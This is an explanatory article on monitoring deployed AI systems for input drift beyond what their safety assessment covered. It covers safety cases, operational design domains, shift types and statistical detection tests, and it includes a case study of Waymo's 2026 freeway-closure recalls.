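# Detecting when an AI system's real-world inputs move outside what its safety assessment covered

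## What a safety assessment covers and how inputs can leave it

Developers test an AI system before they release it. They drive an automated car on certain roads in certain weather, run a hospital model on certain patients' records, and ask a chatbot certain kinds of questions. The system's safety assessment consists of these tests and the reasoning that leads from them to a decision to release. After release, the inputs change. The car company opens in a new city, the hospital admits a different mix of patients, and people find uses for the chatbot that nobody tested. Change over time in a deployed system's inputs is called input drift. Much of it is harmless, but some takes the system into conditions about which the assessment provides no evidence, and an operator who doesn't notice keeps relying on test results that no longer apply.

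More testing before release reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the tests run in controlled settings, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls "inherently limited".

Suppose a company builds a homework assistant on a language model for pupils aged 11 to 16. Testers ask it 5,000 questions on school subjects, and teachers find a serious error in 1% of the answers. The company accepts that rate because a wrong date in a history essay loses a pupil only a mark or two. Some months later, parents who share the family tablet start asking the assistant about medicines. The 1% figure is still correct for the test questions, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant gets a drug dose wrong, and a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong date.

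### Safety cases and their assumptions

Some industries require developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace firms and carmakers adopted it later, and some developers of the most capable AI models have now included it in their safety policies.

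*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope is the part that inputs can drift outside. It describes the system and who can access it, lists the changes that would require a new safety case, and states the assumptions behind the argument, including any excluded uses (the paper's example is medical diagnosis). An assumption can also have an expiry condition. In the paper's sketch for a large language model, the developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and must prepare a new safety case once the model has made those gains.

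Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram, using the notation in the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which is maintained by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers. Claims go in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, and assumptions in ovals marked with an A. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim. For the homework assistant, the top rectangle might read "the assistant is acceptably safe for schoolwork", and an oval beside it might read "users are pupils asking about school subjects". A circle at the bottom would refer to the teachers' marks. When the parents start using the assistant, the assumption becomes false and the marks stop supporting the claim, but the diagram stays the same. Somebody has to check whether the assumption still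 holds, and monitoring inputs is one way to do that.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. Feakins and colleagues object that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed concentrate on the moment of release, whereas safety engineers maintain a safety case until the system goes out of service. Even if both criticisms are right, a written assumption still gives an operator something definite to check.

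### The operational design domain

The car industry has gone furthest in writing such conditions down. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which a system is designed and assessed to operate. The term comes from an American standard for automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces that standard's definition, which covers restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and features of the road and traffic that must be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard, requires objective limits. For example, if a car can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify rainfall below 2.5 millimetres an hour.

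A sensor can check a limit like that. Even for cars, however, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) adds that experts find an ODD harder to write by hand as the system grows more complex, and proposes deriving it from data. Still, a car has one job, many of the conditions that matter to it are physical quantities, and its maker can build it to stop or hand back control at the boundary.

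A general chatbot has no such list. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate because the models have too many applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. She proposes that developers assess each intended application separately and describe its users, the other people it affects, the routes by which data reach the model, and the assets at stake. Buhl and colleagues also think safety cases may have to be limited to specific applications, but they point out that this would give up some of the benefit that developers and society gain when a system can safely do more things.

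Even a developer who accepts a narrow domain has trouble defining its boundary, because free text has no unit of measurement. For example, "how much iron does a teenager need?" could be a biology homework question or a medical one. The developer also can't rely on the model to refuse questions outside the domain, so the homework company should expect its assistant to answer the parents. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models set up for one purpose refuse questions beyond it. Every model tested did badly, though short additions to the prompt improved results substantially.

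An input inside the written domain is not guaranteed to be safe either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned that sign if only a few training images contain it. The evidence covers a kind of input only if the assessment tested something sufficiently like it, however common that kind is. Ten questions a day about insulin may therefore not be covered at all, even when a flood of questions about fractions before an exam is well covered.

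### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort changes in data by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, *x* is an input and *y* is the correct response to it, which they call the label. If the homework assistant must choose, for each question, between answering and referring the user to a doctor or another adult, then *p(x)* describes how often each kind of question arrives, *p(y)* describes how often each response is right, and *p(y|x)* describes which response is right for a given question. The definitions below follow Hodge and colleagues.

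In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the distribution of correct responses to a given input, *p(y|x)*, does not. For example, parents ask about mixing medicines, which pupils hardly ever did. The right response to such a question is the same as before, but the assistant now gets these questions more often, and nobody tested how well it answers them.

In a label shift, *p(y)*, how often each response is the right one, changes, while *p(x|y)*, the distribution of questions that call for a given response, stays the same. Suppose referral used to be right for 1 question in 200 and is now right for 1 in 20, but the questions that call for it are worded as before. The change matters most for ambiguous questions. If "what happens if you take too much paracetamol?" is ten times as common among questions that need referral as among ordinary ones, then by Bayes' rule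 the chance that it needs referral rises from about 5% (odds of 10 to 199) to about 34% (odds of 10 to 19). An assistant tuned to the old proportions will answer too many such questions itself instead of referring them.

In a concept shift, *p(x)* stays the same and *p(y|x)* changes. Suppose a regulator issues a warning about a common hay-fever tablet. Questions about the tablet read as they did the day before, but the right response is now to refer. No test on the inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, however much data the operator collects, because the inputs haven't changed. The operator has to learn of it from checked answers, complaints or the regulator's notice.

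Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. The parents' arrival would probably change both the mix of questions and the share that need referral.

### Changed, unfamiliar or harmful

People often treat an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another: whether the stream of inputs has changed, whether a single input is unfamiliar, and whether the change matters for safety.

To find out whether the stream has changed, an operator compares a recent sample of inputs with a reference distribution, the set of inputs treated as normal (choosing it is a separate problem). A two-sample test then assesses whether the two collections plausibly come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran such tests on image data in *Failing Loudly* (2018), and they make clear that comparing whole collections does not show whether any particular input belongs. For example, revision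 questions to the homework assistant might triple in the week before exams, which would change the stream even if every question in it were familiar.

If one pupil pastes in a paragraph of Welsh, that input is unfamiliar, but the overall stream of inputs barely changes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores a single input by how much it differs from the reference data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the original distribution, so it need not indicate a shift. They also doubt that the usual scores measure unfamiliarity. Many measure how uncertain a classifier is about its answer, but a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with full confidence if the picture contains features that separate the two.

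Showing that a shift is harmful requires a different kind of evidence. A harmful shift is input drift that raises the system's error or harm rate above an agreed limit. According to Rabanser and colleagues, distributions shift constantly in practice and the changes are often benign, so if every shift raised an alarm, most alarms would need no action. But an operator can't calculate the error rate on new inputs without the correct answers, which rarely come with the inputs. For the homework assistant, a pharmacist would have to check a sample of the medical replies.

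### False alarms, missed detections and power

A detector can signal a change that hasn't happened (a false alarm) or fail to signal one that has (a missed detection). A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Power depends heavily on how much data the operator examines.

Suppose medical questions normally make up 1% of the homework assistant's traffic and the share rises to 3%. The company reads 100 conversations picked at random and raises an alarm if four or more are medical. This rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time when the share is still 1%, and it catches the rise to 3% only about 35% of the time. If the company reads 1,000 conversations and raises an alarm at 18 or more medical ones, the false-alarm rate stays below 2% and the rule catches the rise more than 99% of the time.

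Detecting smaller changes requires reading many more conversations, since the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the change. To catch a rise from 1% to 1.1% four times in five, with false alarms 5% of the time, the company would have to read about 60,000 conversations.

False alarms also accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on a stream that never changes, will produce about 18 false alarms a year. A detector that scores single inputs and wrongly flags 1 in 100 will flag 10,000 messages a day on a service that receives a million. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to set a numerical target, a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, before they build the detector. A request for a "robust" detector is too vague to guide them.

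### Tests, fixed categories and clusters

The arithmetic above works only if somebody thought to count medical questions. To notice a change that nobody anticipated, an operator needs a general way to compare texts, and most current methods use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network produces for a text or image so that similar items lie close together. "Can I take two Nurofen?" and "maximum dose of ibuprofen" have no words in common, but a good embedding puts them near each other and far from a question about the Tudors. Rabanser and colleagues warn that when a method reduces inputs to fewer numbers, different inputs can end up with the same ones, so a real shift may go undetected, although they think this is unlikely unless someone engineers it.

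Operators look for change in three main ways. They can run a statistical test on embeddings or other numerical summaries, which may show that this month's inputs differ from last month's but not how. They can train a classifier to sort conversations into a usage taxonomy, a fixed list of categories, and track each category's share. If the homework company's categories are "maths, science, languages, history, other", the parents' questions will mostly increase the share of "other", or go unnoticed in "science". Or they can use clustering, which groups conversations by similarity without fixed categories, and then read or summarise each group. If there were enough questions about children's fevers to form a cluster, its topic would be easy to recognise.

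Whether detection methods work better with or without labelled examples depends on what the operator already knows. Hodge and colleagues' review of out-of-distribution detectors for autonomous systems finds that methods trained on labelled examples tend to do better where the labels are complete and accurate. Unlabelled methods such as clustering can discover patterns that nobody specified, but they are sensitive to noise and often perform poorly on very large datasets.

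The following cases range from driverless cars and hospital models to chatbots and the interfaces other companies use to build on a model. They show how small a change operators have detected, how much of the inputs they can read under privacy protections, how they try to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, and what, if anything, happens after an alarm.

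## Driverless cars: a written list of operating conditions and its limits

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and the company twice stopped freeway rides nationwide. This happened even though a written operational design domain (ODD) ought to work well for such a service, since the company chooses the roads and can update or restrict all the cars because it owns them.

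### The freeway closures of 2026

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

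In June Waymo recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update designed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. The recall filing says cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, while *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that freeway rides came back gradually from late July.

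The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

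On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", which it based on the cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

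Later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice. The other was for the closed lanes. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The company says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

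### How a car checks its operating conditions

A car can check many of the conditions in its written operational design domain (ODD) while it drives. It can match its position to a stored map to determine whether it is inside the approved area and whether the road is a freeway or a city street. It can compare data from rain sensors, cameras and weather reports with the weather limits. The car can also monitor its own sensors, for example by checking whether a camera lens is dirty or whether two sensors give conflicting readings of the same object.

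The right response to a failed check depends on how much warning there is. If heavy rain is forecast, the operator can decline the trip. If the rain starts during the trip, the car can slow down, leave the freeway or request help from remote staff. If it can't continue safely, it should make a minimal-risk stop, halting where it is least likely to cause a crash, preferably off the road. Stopping in a moving freeway lane can be as dangerous as driving on, so the car has to detect the problem early enough to reach a shoulder or an exit.

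False alarms are therefore a problem, and even simple checks produce many of them. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, built a monitor for a Renault model that inspects photographs of welds. They ran the model on artificially altered images to find the ranges of brightness and blur within which it performed well, and programmed the monitor to raise an alarm at any image outside those ranges. A French testing laboratory then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of fault, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. Somebody in a factory can look at the weld again after a false alarm, but a car that stopped on a freeway at every false alarm would itself be a hazard.

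One remedy is to wait and see whether the fault persists. Kaakai and Raffi favour monitoring the recent past as well as the present, because a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, though they had no results yet for that part of their design. However, a car at 65 miles an hour travels 29 metres for every second the monitor waits.

### A listed condition or an unnamed situation

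If a car drives into rain heavier than its limit, a working rainfall check will detect that it has left its listed operating conditions. But a car may meet something that nobody put on the list, such as a carnival float reversing down an exit ramp. If the road is approved, the weather is dry and the sensors work, every check will still pass.

The closures were not of this second kind. In April the cars drove past signs into closures that crews had planned in advance. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software either missed the construction zone or ranked it too low, which implies that the software already treated construction zones as a hazard. By November Waymo had described the same hazard in a federal recall. The recall notice does not include Waymo's ODD, so the ODD may have excluded closed lanes, or it may have included roads with construction and relied on the car to keep out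 of the closed part. In either case, Waymo knew about the hazard and the cars failed to avoid it.

They failed because a closed lane is much harder to check than rainfall. A stored map doesn't show cones that a crew put out an hour ago, so the car has to recognise the closure from cones and signs, using the same perception software whose mistakes the check should catch. Kaakai and Raffi's design principles include that a monitor should not fail in the same way as the system it monitors, which is what happens when the car misses the cones.

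The police incident of 6 November is harder to classify. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Perhaps nobody had considered police slowing traffic on an open freeway, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone had.

Even a car that detects a dangerous condition may respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, and NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The company has dealt with the freeway closures similarly. Its cars could not reliably stay out of closed lanes, so it excluded freeways altogether, a broader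 condition that a map can check. This works, but it also rules out freeway trips that would have been safe.

### The written domain and the real one

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think written domains have a more basic problem than missing checks. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and signs, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles well may not match any category a person would write down. The model's real operating domain therefore differs from the written one. One of their examples is an image-recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus.

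Another example is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental automated car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, lost the information about where the pedestrian was heading, and did not warn the distracted safety driver. Few people would consider someone pushing a bicycle an unusual condition. Conversely, fog or rain that makes driving harder for a person may not impair the model.

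Ryan and McDermid argue that a longer list of operating conditions and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give engineers false confidence. They propose that engineers instead probe the trained model to find out where it actually works, then design safeguards and detectors around the gaps. Engineers would retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and no other measure is more effective, partly because retraining can change where the model works and force them to revise the safeguards. Their position paper reports no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

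Waymo's experience that year fits their argument fairly well, because its cars entered closed lanes again a few months after the company updated the software to deal with construction zones. But one of Waymo's two explanations for the May incidents was that the software ranked hazards wrongly, which can happen even when it has recognised the cones. Mapping what the model recognises might not have exposed that fault.

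### Safety performance indicators

Whatever the cause of a failure, the company needs to know when a claim in its safety case no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor their claims with safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to one claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

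Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars enter closed freeway lanes no more than once per million freeway miles. The fleet drives two million freeway miles a month, so at the limit it would average two entries a month. Because the count varies by chance, the company treats only six or more entries in a month as a breach. A fleet just within the limit would reach six in only about 1.7% of months, so a breach is strong evidence against the claim. However, the test has low statistical power. If the true rate is twice the limit, the count reaches six in only about 21% of months, and at four times the limit it reaches six in about 81%.

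Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. To stay within this invented limit, the fleet would have had to drive 11 million freeway miles in that time, or about 61 miles a day for each of the 4,488 recalled cars. That is unlikely, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its areas.

A lagging indicator counts incidents after they happen. UL 4600 also requires developers to use leading indicators, which should give warning before a serious loss. The company in the example could count the times a car starts to steer into a closed lane and corrects itself. If it accepts 100 such corrections a month and sets the alarm threshold at 125, it will get a false alarm in about 1% of months and detect a 50% increase about 98% of the time. Counting more frequent events makes smaller changes detectable, but this helps only if those events predict the rarer, more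 serious ones. The standard therefore strongly recommends that developers check the predictions of leading indicators against later lagging data.

An indicator within its threshold doesn't prove that its claim is true. Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator may miss violations of its claim, and that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim. They suggest a second layer of monitoring to detect losses that no lower-level indicator predicted. For example, if cars entered closed lanes while every measure of cone recognition stayed within its limit, engineers would know that those measures were inadequate.

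After a breach, engineers should look for the root cause and respond in proportion to the added risk. They might lower the cars' speed, exclude certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. They may also have to change the software, the safety case or the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues concede that any of these responses may come too late.

### Why a good average doesn't settle the matter

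Waymo's overall safety record is good. Sataua reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than it would expect of comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

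The closed-lane problem could hardly have shown up in these figures. None of the incidents led to a collision, so they did not add to the crash count, however close the cars came to the workers.

Even if a rare condition did cause crashes, they would barely affect the average. Waymo claimed 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, a figure quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An 82% reduction implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. If one mile in 10,000 ran beside a freeway closure (27,000 miles in all), and Waymo's cars crashed there 20 times as often as human drivers do on average, that would add about two crashes, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

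The average also combines different versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars now on the road may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

Waymo can learn how often its cars enter closed lanes only from their encounters with closed lanes. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry, all with the same software and with a realistic variety of cones, signs and lighting.

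## Statistical tests for a changed stream of inputs: the "Failing Loudly" experiment

Waymo can count how often its cars enter closed lanes because it knows which event to look for. Many operators have only two collections of inputs, last year's and this week's, and don't know what might differ between them. In *Failing Loudly* (2018, revised 2019), Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for finding such a difference in images. Their tests compare two fixed collections once, and much of the later work adapts such tests to run continuously.

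### From images to a p-value

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and tests that compare so many numbers at once tend to have little power. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reduce each image to fewer numbers, often 10 or 32. One of their techniques, principal component analysis, finds the combinations of pixels that vary most across the images. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image.

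They then compare the reduced old inputs with the reduced new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number at a time. If *F(z)* is the share of old inputs for which the number is at most *z*, and *G(z)* is the same share of new inputs, the KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

*Z* = max |*F(z)* − *G(z)*|, over all values of *z*

Suppose the number is the length of a question to the homework assistant. If 30% of old questions and 45% of new ones have ten words or fewer, and the gap is no wider at any other length, then *Z* is 0.15.

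The last step turns the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same source. The operator raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, α, which is also the false-alarm rate of a single test. Rabanser and colleagues set α at 0.05.

If each image is reduced to ten numbers, the operator runs ten KS tests, and each can raise a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, *K*. The operator raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/*K*, which is 0.005 for ten tests.

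Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers together. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues use *k(x, y)* = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between inputs. The estimate is then

MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average similarity between two different old inputs, *B* the average between two different new ones, and *C* the average between an old input and a new one. If *A* is 0.60, *B* is 0.62 and *C* is 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. To get a p-value, the operator shuffles the old and new inputs together, divides them at random and recalculates MMD² many times. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

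Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, since the Bonferroni correction is strict.

### Testing a classifier's own outputs

An operator who already runs a classifier can use its outputs as the reduced numbers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this black-box shift detection because it needs only those outputs. The paper's hypothetical example is a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed.

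Lipton and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds under three conditions, so that unchanged outputs imply an unchanged mix of correct answers. First, the shift must be a label shift, in which pneumonia, for example, becomes more or less common but looks the same on an X-ray. Second, the training data must include every class. Third, the classifier's pattern of answers must distinguish the classes. With two classes, the third condition requires only that the model flag sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

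Under the same conditions, the operator can calculate the new mix. Suppose the model flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. If a share *q* of patients has pneumonia, the model will flag 0.6*q* + 0.0004(1 − *q*) of all patients. At *q* = 0.1%, this gives the usual flag rate of 0.1%. Setting it equal to January's 5% gives *q* ≈ 8.3%, so the share of patients with pneumonia is higher than the share flagged.

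Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked well for many changes other than label shifts. It worked best when they tested the classifier's probabilities for every class instead of only its top answer.

### Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new

An operator can also train a new classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The operator labels each input "old" or "new", shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the inputs haven't changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the number of correct answers will vary like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

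Their formula for the test's power shows how much data this takes. If the classifier is right with probability 0.5 + ε on *n* held-out inputs, half of them old and half new, then at a 5% false-alarm rate

power ≈ Φ((ε√*n* − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 10% of new inputs differ in a way that a perfect classifier would recognise. It would label those "new" and everything else "old", and would be right 55% of the time, so ε is 0.05. The test would detect the change about 41% of the time with 200 held-out inputs and 94% of the time with 1,000.

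If medical questions rose from 1% to 3% of the homework assistant's traffic, even the best possible domain classifier would be only 51% accurate. Detecting the rise four times in five would take about 15,500 held-out conversations. If the company already counts medical questions, 1,000 would be enough.

A domain classifier also helps to explain a change, because the operator can look at the inputs it most confidently labels "new". This reduces users' privacy. The test itself can run on stored numbers, but to learn what changed, somebody has to read users' messages or have software summarise them.

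### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). They simulated ten types of shift. Three added visual noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images to different degrees. One made small changes designed to fool a classifier (adversarial changes), and one removed images of one class. The last two changed both the images and the mix of classes. In most cases, they tested the shift with 10%, 50% and 100% of images affected. They ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 new images and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

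KS tests on the classifier's probabilities performed best overall. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that they detected.

| | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| 10% of images altered | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| All images altered | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Small shifts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |

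The 79% is an average over this particular set of shifts, so an operator can't take it as the chance of detecting the next real shift. With 10,000 images, the tests always detected the strongest noise but detected the faintest only 10% of the time. The domain classifier detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images, but 67% with 10,000.

A change that affects one input in ten is large for a chatbot, but the best method missed a third of such changes even with 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that scoring inputs individually may work better when so few are affected.

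### Significant but unimportant differences

The researchers also ran the tests on MNIST's original training and test sets, which should have been alike, and detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier found most unusual were sixes, so Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the two sets pixel by pixel. This gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The training sixes lean slightly to the right and the test sixes are more open and centred, but this difference did not harm the digit classifier's performance.

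The dataset's history suggests a reason. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the digits to their writers. About half of the 10,000 test images come from 250 high-school students, and different students wrote the student digits in the training set. The other half come from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. A KS test assumes the images are independent, but 5,000 digits by 48 people reveal much less about handwriting in general than 5,000 digits by 5,000 people. A few people's habits can therefore produce a tiny p-value. The same can happen with a chatbot if a handful of heavy users send thousands of messages.

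Even with independent inputs, a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With 100 old and 100 new inputs, a KS test at the 5% level finds a significant change only if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least about 19 percentage points. With 10,000 of each, the threshold is 1.9 points, and with a million of each, it is 0.19 points. A popular service that tested all its traffic would find a significant change almost every day.

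*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports examples from models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, five standard detectors easily separated new data from old, but the models lost less accuracy than the paper's threshold for harm of about 4.8 percentage points. An operator should therefore report the size of a change along with its p-value and test separately for harm.

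### Changes that a test cannot see

Reducing inputs to a few numbers can hide a change, no matter how much data the operator collects. If the homework company's subject classifier labels questions about children's fevers "science" as confidently as the biology questions they replace, its outputs won't change. The company could monitor several summaries, such as embeddings, question lengths and times of day, but each extra test makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter.

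A detector can also miss a change that is present in its inputs. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated monitoring census records with 14 features and shifted only people's ages, by 5 to 20 years. MMD with its default settings almost never detected the change. KS tests detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of the affected days.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Each of these tests controls the false-alarm rate for only one comparison, so false alarms accumulate with daily use. At a 5% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days of unchanged inputs is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Many operators test overlapping batches, such as the latest seven days. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) points out that this makes false alarms harder to control, because the results are no longer independent.

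Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They calculated a lower limit for an average, using a standard method that should put the limit above the true average 10% of the time. The method met that target when they calculated the limit once. When they recalculated it repeatedly as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

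A Bonferroni correction can spread the permitted error over all future tests, but the threshold soon becomes very strict. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, a total false-alarm rate of 5% gives the thirtieth test a threshold of about 0.003%. The correction also does not account for the data that successive tests share, which reduces its statistical power.

Thresholds can also be too conservative. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) found that some existing detectors raised false alarms far less often than their operators intended, which also delayed real detections. The paper's method simulates many unchanged streams from the reference data and chooses thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step.

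### A bet that nothing has changed

A test martingale lets an operator check after every input and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) builds one from a domain classifier. The method pairs each new input with an old one, and the classifier predicts which is newer. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the classifier will be right half the time.

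The test works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each guess. After *n* guesses, of which *S* were right, the gambler has

*M* = e^*S* / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*

Each right guess multiplies the money by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. If the guesses are right, right, wrong and right, £1 becomes £1.46, £2.14, £1.15 and £1.68. When right and wrong guesses are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches £*C* is then at most 1/*C*, by a theorem of Joseph Doob. If the operator raises an alarm at £100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. Thirteen right guesses in a row would be enough to reach £100.

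Luo and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow a runway's centre line. They trained the classifier on morning and afternoon images and then supplied evening ones in order. Over 100 trials, their method never missed the change and raised the alarm after 14 images on average. An earlier martingale method took 161 images on average and missed the change 34 times. In 300 trials with no change, Luo and colleagues' method raised 2 false alarms.

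The gambler should bet less when the change in the inputs is smaller. At the stakes above, the money tends to shrink unless the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake a fifth of the money on each guess, and will need about 229 guesses to reach £100.

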